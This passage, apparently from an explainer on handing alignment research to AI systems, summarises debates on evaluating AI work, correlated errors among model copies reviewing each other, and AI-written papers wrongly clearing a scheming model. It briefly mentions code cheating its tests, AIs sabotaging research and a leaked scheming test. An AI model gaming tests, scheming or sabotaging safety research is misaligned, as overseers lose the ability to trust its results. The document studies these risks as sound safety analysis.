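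A commenter disputes the comparison and argues that in most fields, people don't need to be good at evaluating work, because failures become obvious. Code that cheats its tests doesn't run properly, and a bad head of marketing brings in no customers. The commenter imagines an owner who gives an AI system $100,000 and promises it a reward for turning this into $1 billion. The owner waits a year before paying the reward, so that lawyers, accountants or the police can discover any wrongdoing. A sufficiently capable system could do very profitable work under this arrangement, even though the owner has no special skill in judging its plans. Companies could then automate much of the economy without solving the problem that alignment researchers need them to solve.

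Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that training on such distant rewards is slow and that examples are scarce. The commenter replied that people reached the moon without training on earlier moon landings. If general training produces that kind of ability, companies need better evaluation less than Carlsmith supposes. They would still need it where harm is slow to appear or hard to trace, as with drugs, but commercial pressure seems a weaker reason for hope than his plan to begin with experiments.

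### Errors that every copy shares

A comment under Leike's post argues that if copies of one model, or a few similar models, do most of the research and check each other's work, they may all make the same mistake and fail to notice it. Human science corrects many of its mistakes because different groups work independently and criticise each other.

Suppose n reviewers each make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

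σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the reviewers are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as n grows. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance never falls below σ²/2, so a thousand such copies are no more reliable than two independent reviewers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same concern to the overall decision about whether a new system is safe. It considers ten AI-written papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If each paper has a 20% chance of wrongly reassuring people about a scheming model, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them reassuring, the chance is at least 5%. Even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct, people could still be far too confident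 because they misjudged how the papers' errors were related.

The argument made by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute applies even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it. They accept that people also share false assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments eventually corrected them. But people might discover that they were wrong about an AI system's safety only after deploying it.

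They also expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Debate and similar methods also don't yet have a good way to combine many uncertain, related pieces of evidence into one probability.

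Leike agreed in the comments that shared errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When people notice that the models keep making a mistake, they can change the instructions to avoid it. This should work for the file name, which anyone can understand once they have noticed it, but not for errors that human reviewers also miss. Human review can still catch some errors that another copy of the model would miss, since people and Anthropic's Sonnet often made different mistakes in the study by Shi and colleagues.

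The commenter also argued that people can't check all the doubtful judgements separately, because they occur throughout the work. Even an agent that is only writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, but he called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

They also disagreed about what happens as models improve. Leike said that a human-level AI researcher doesn't need to generalise far beyond people, so developers can collect examples from human alignment researchers. The AI researcher would then have to solve the problem of generalising further. The commenter answered that a model which produces many papers' worth of work in a week will develop a sense of what is worth pursuing that it can't explain. People would then have to follow its judgement without understanding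 it or give up much of the speed that made delegation attractive.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how many errors people would miss. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would search for them with AI help. Because the first team would know where the errors are, the researchers could count how many each kind of review misses. The result would apply most directly to the kinds of errors someone thought to plant.
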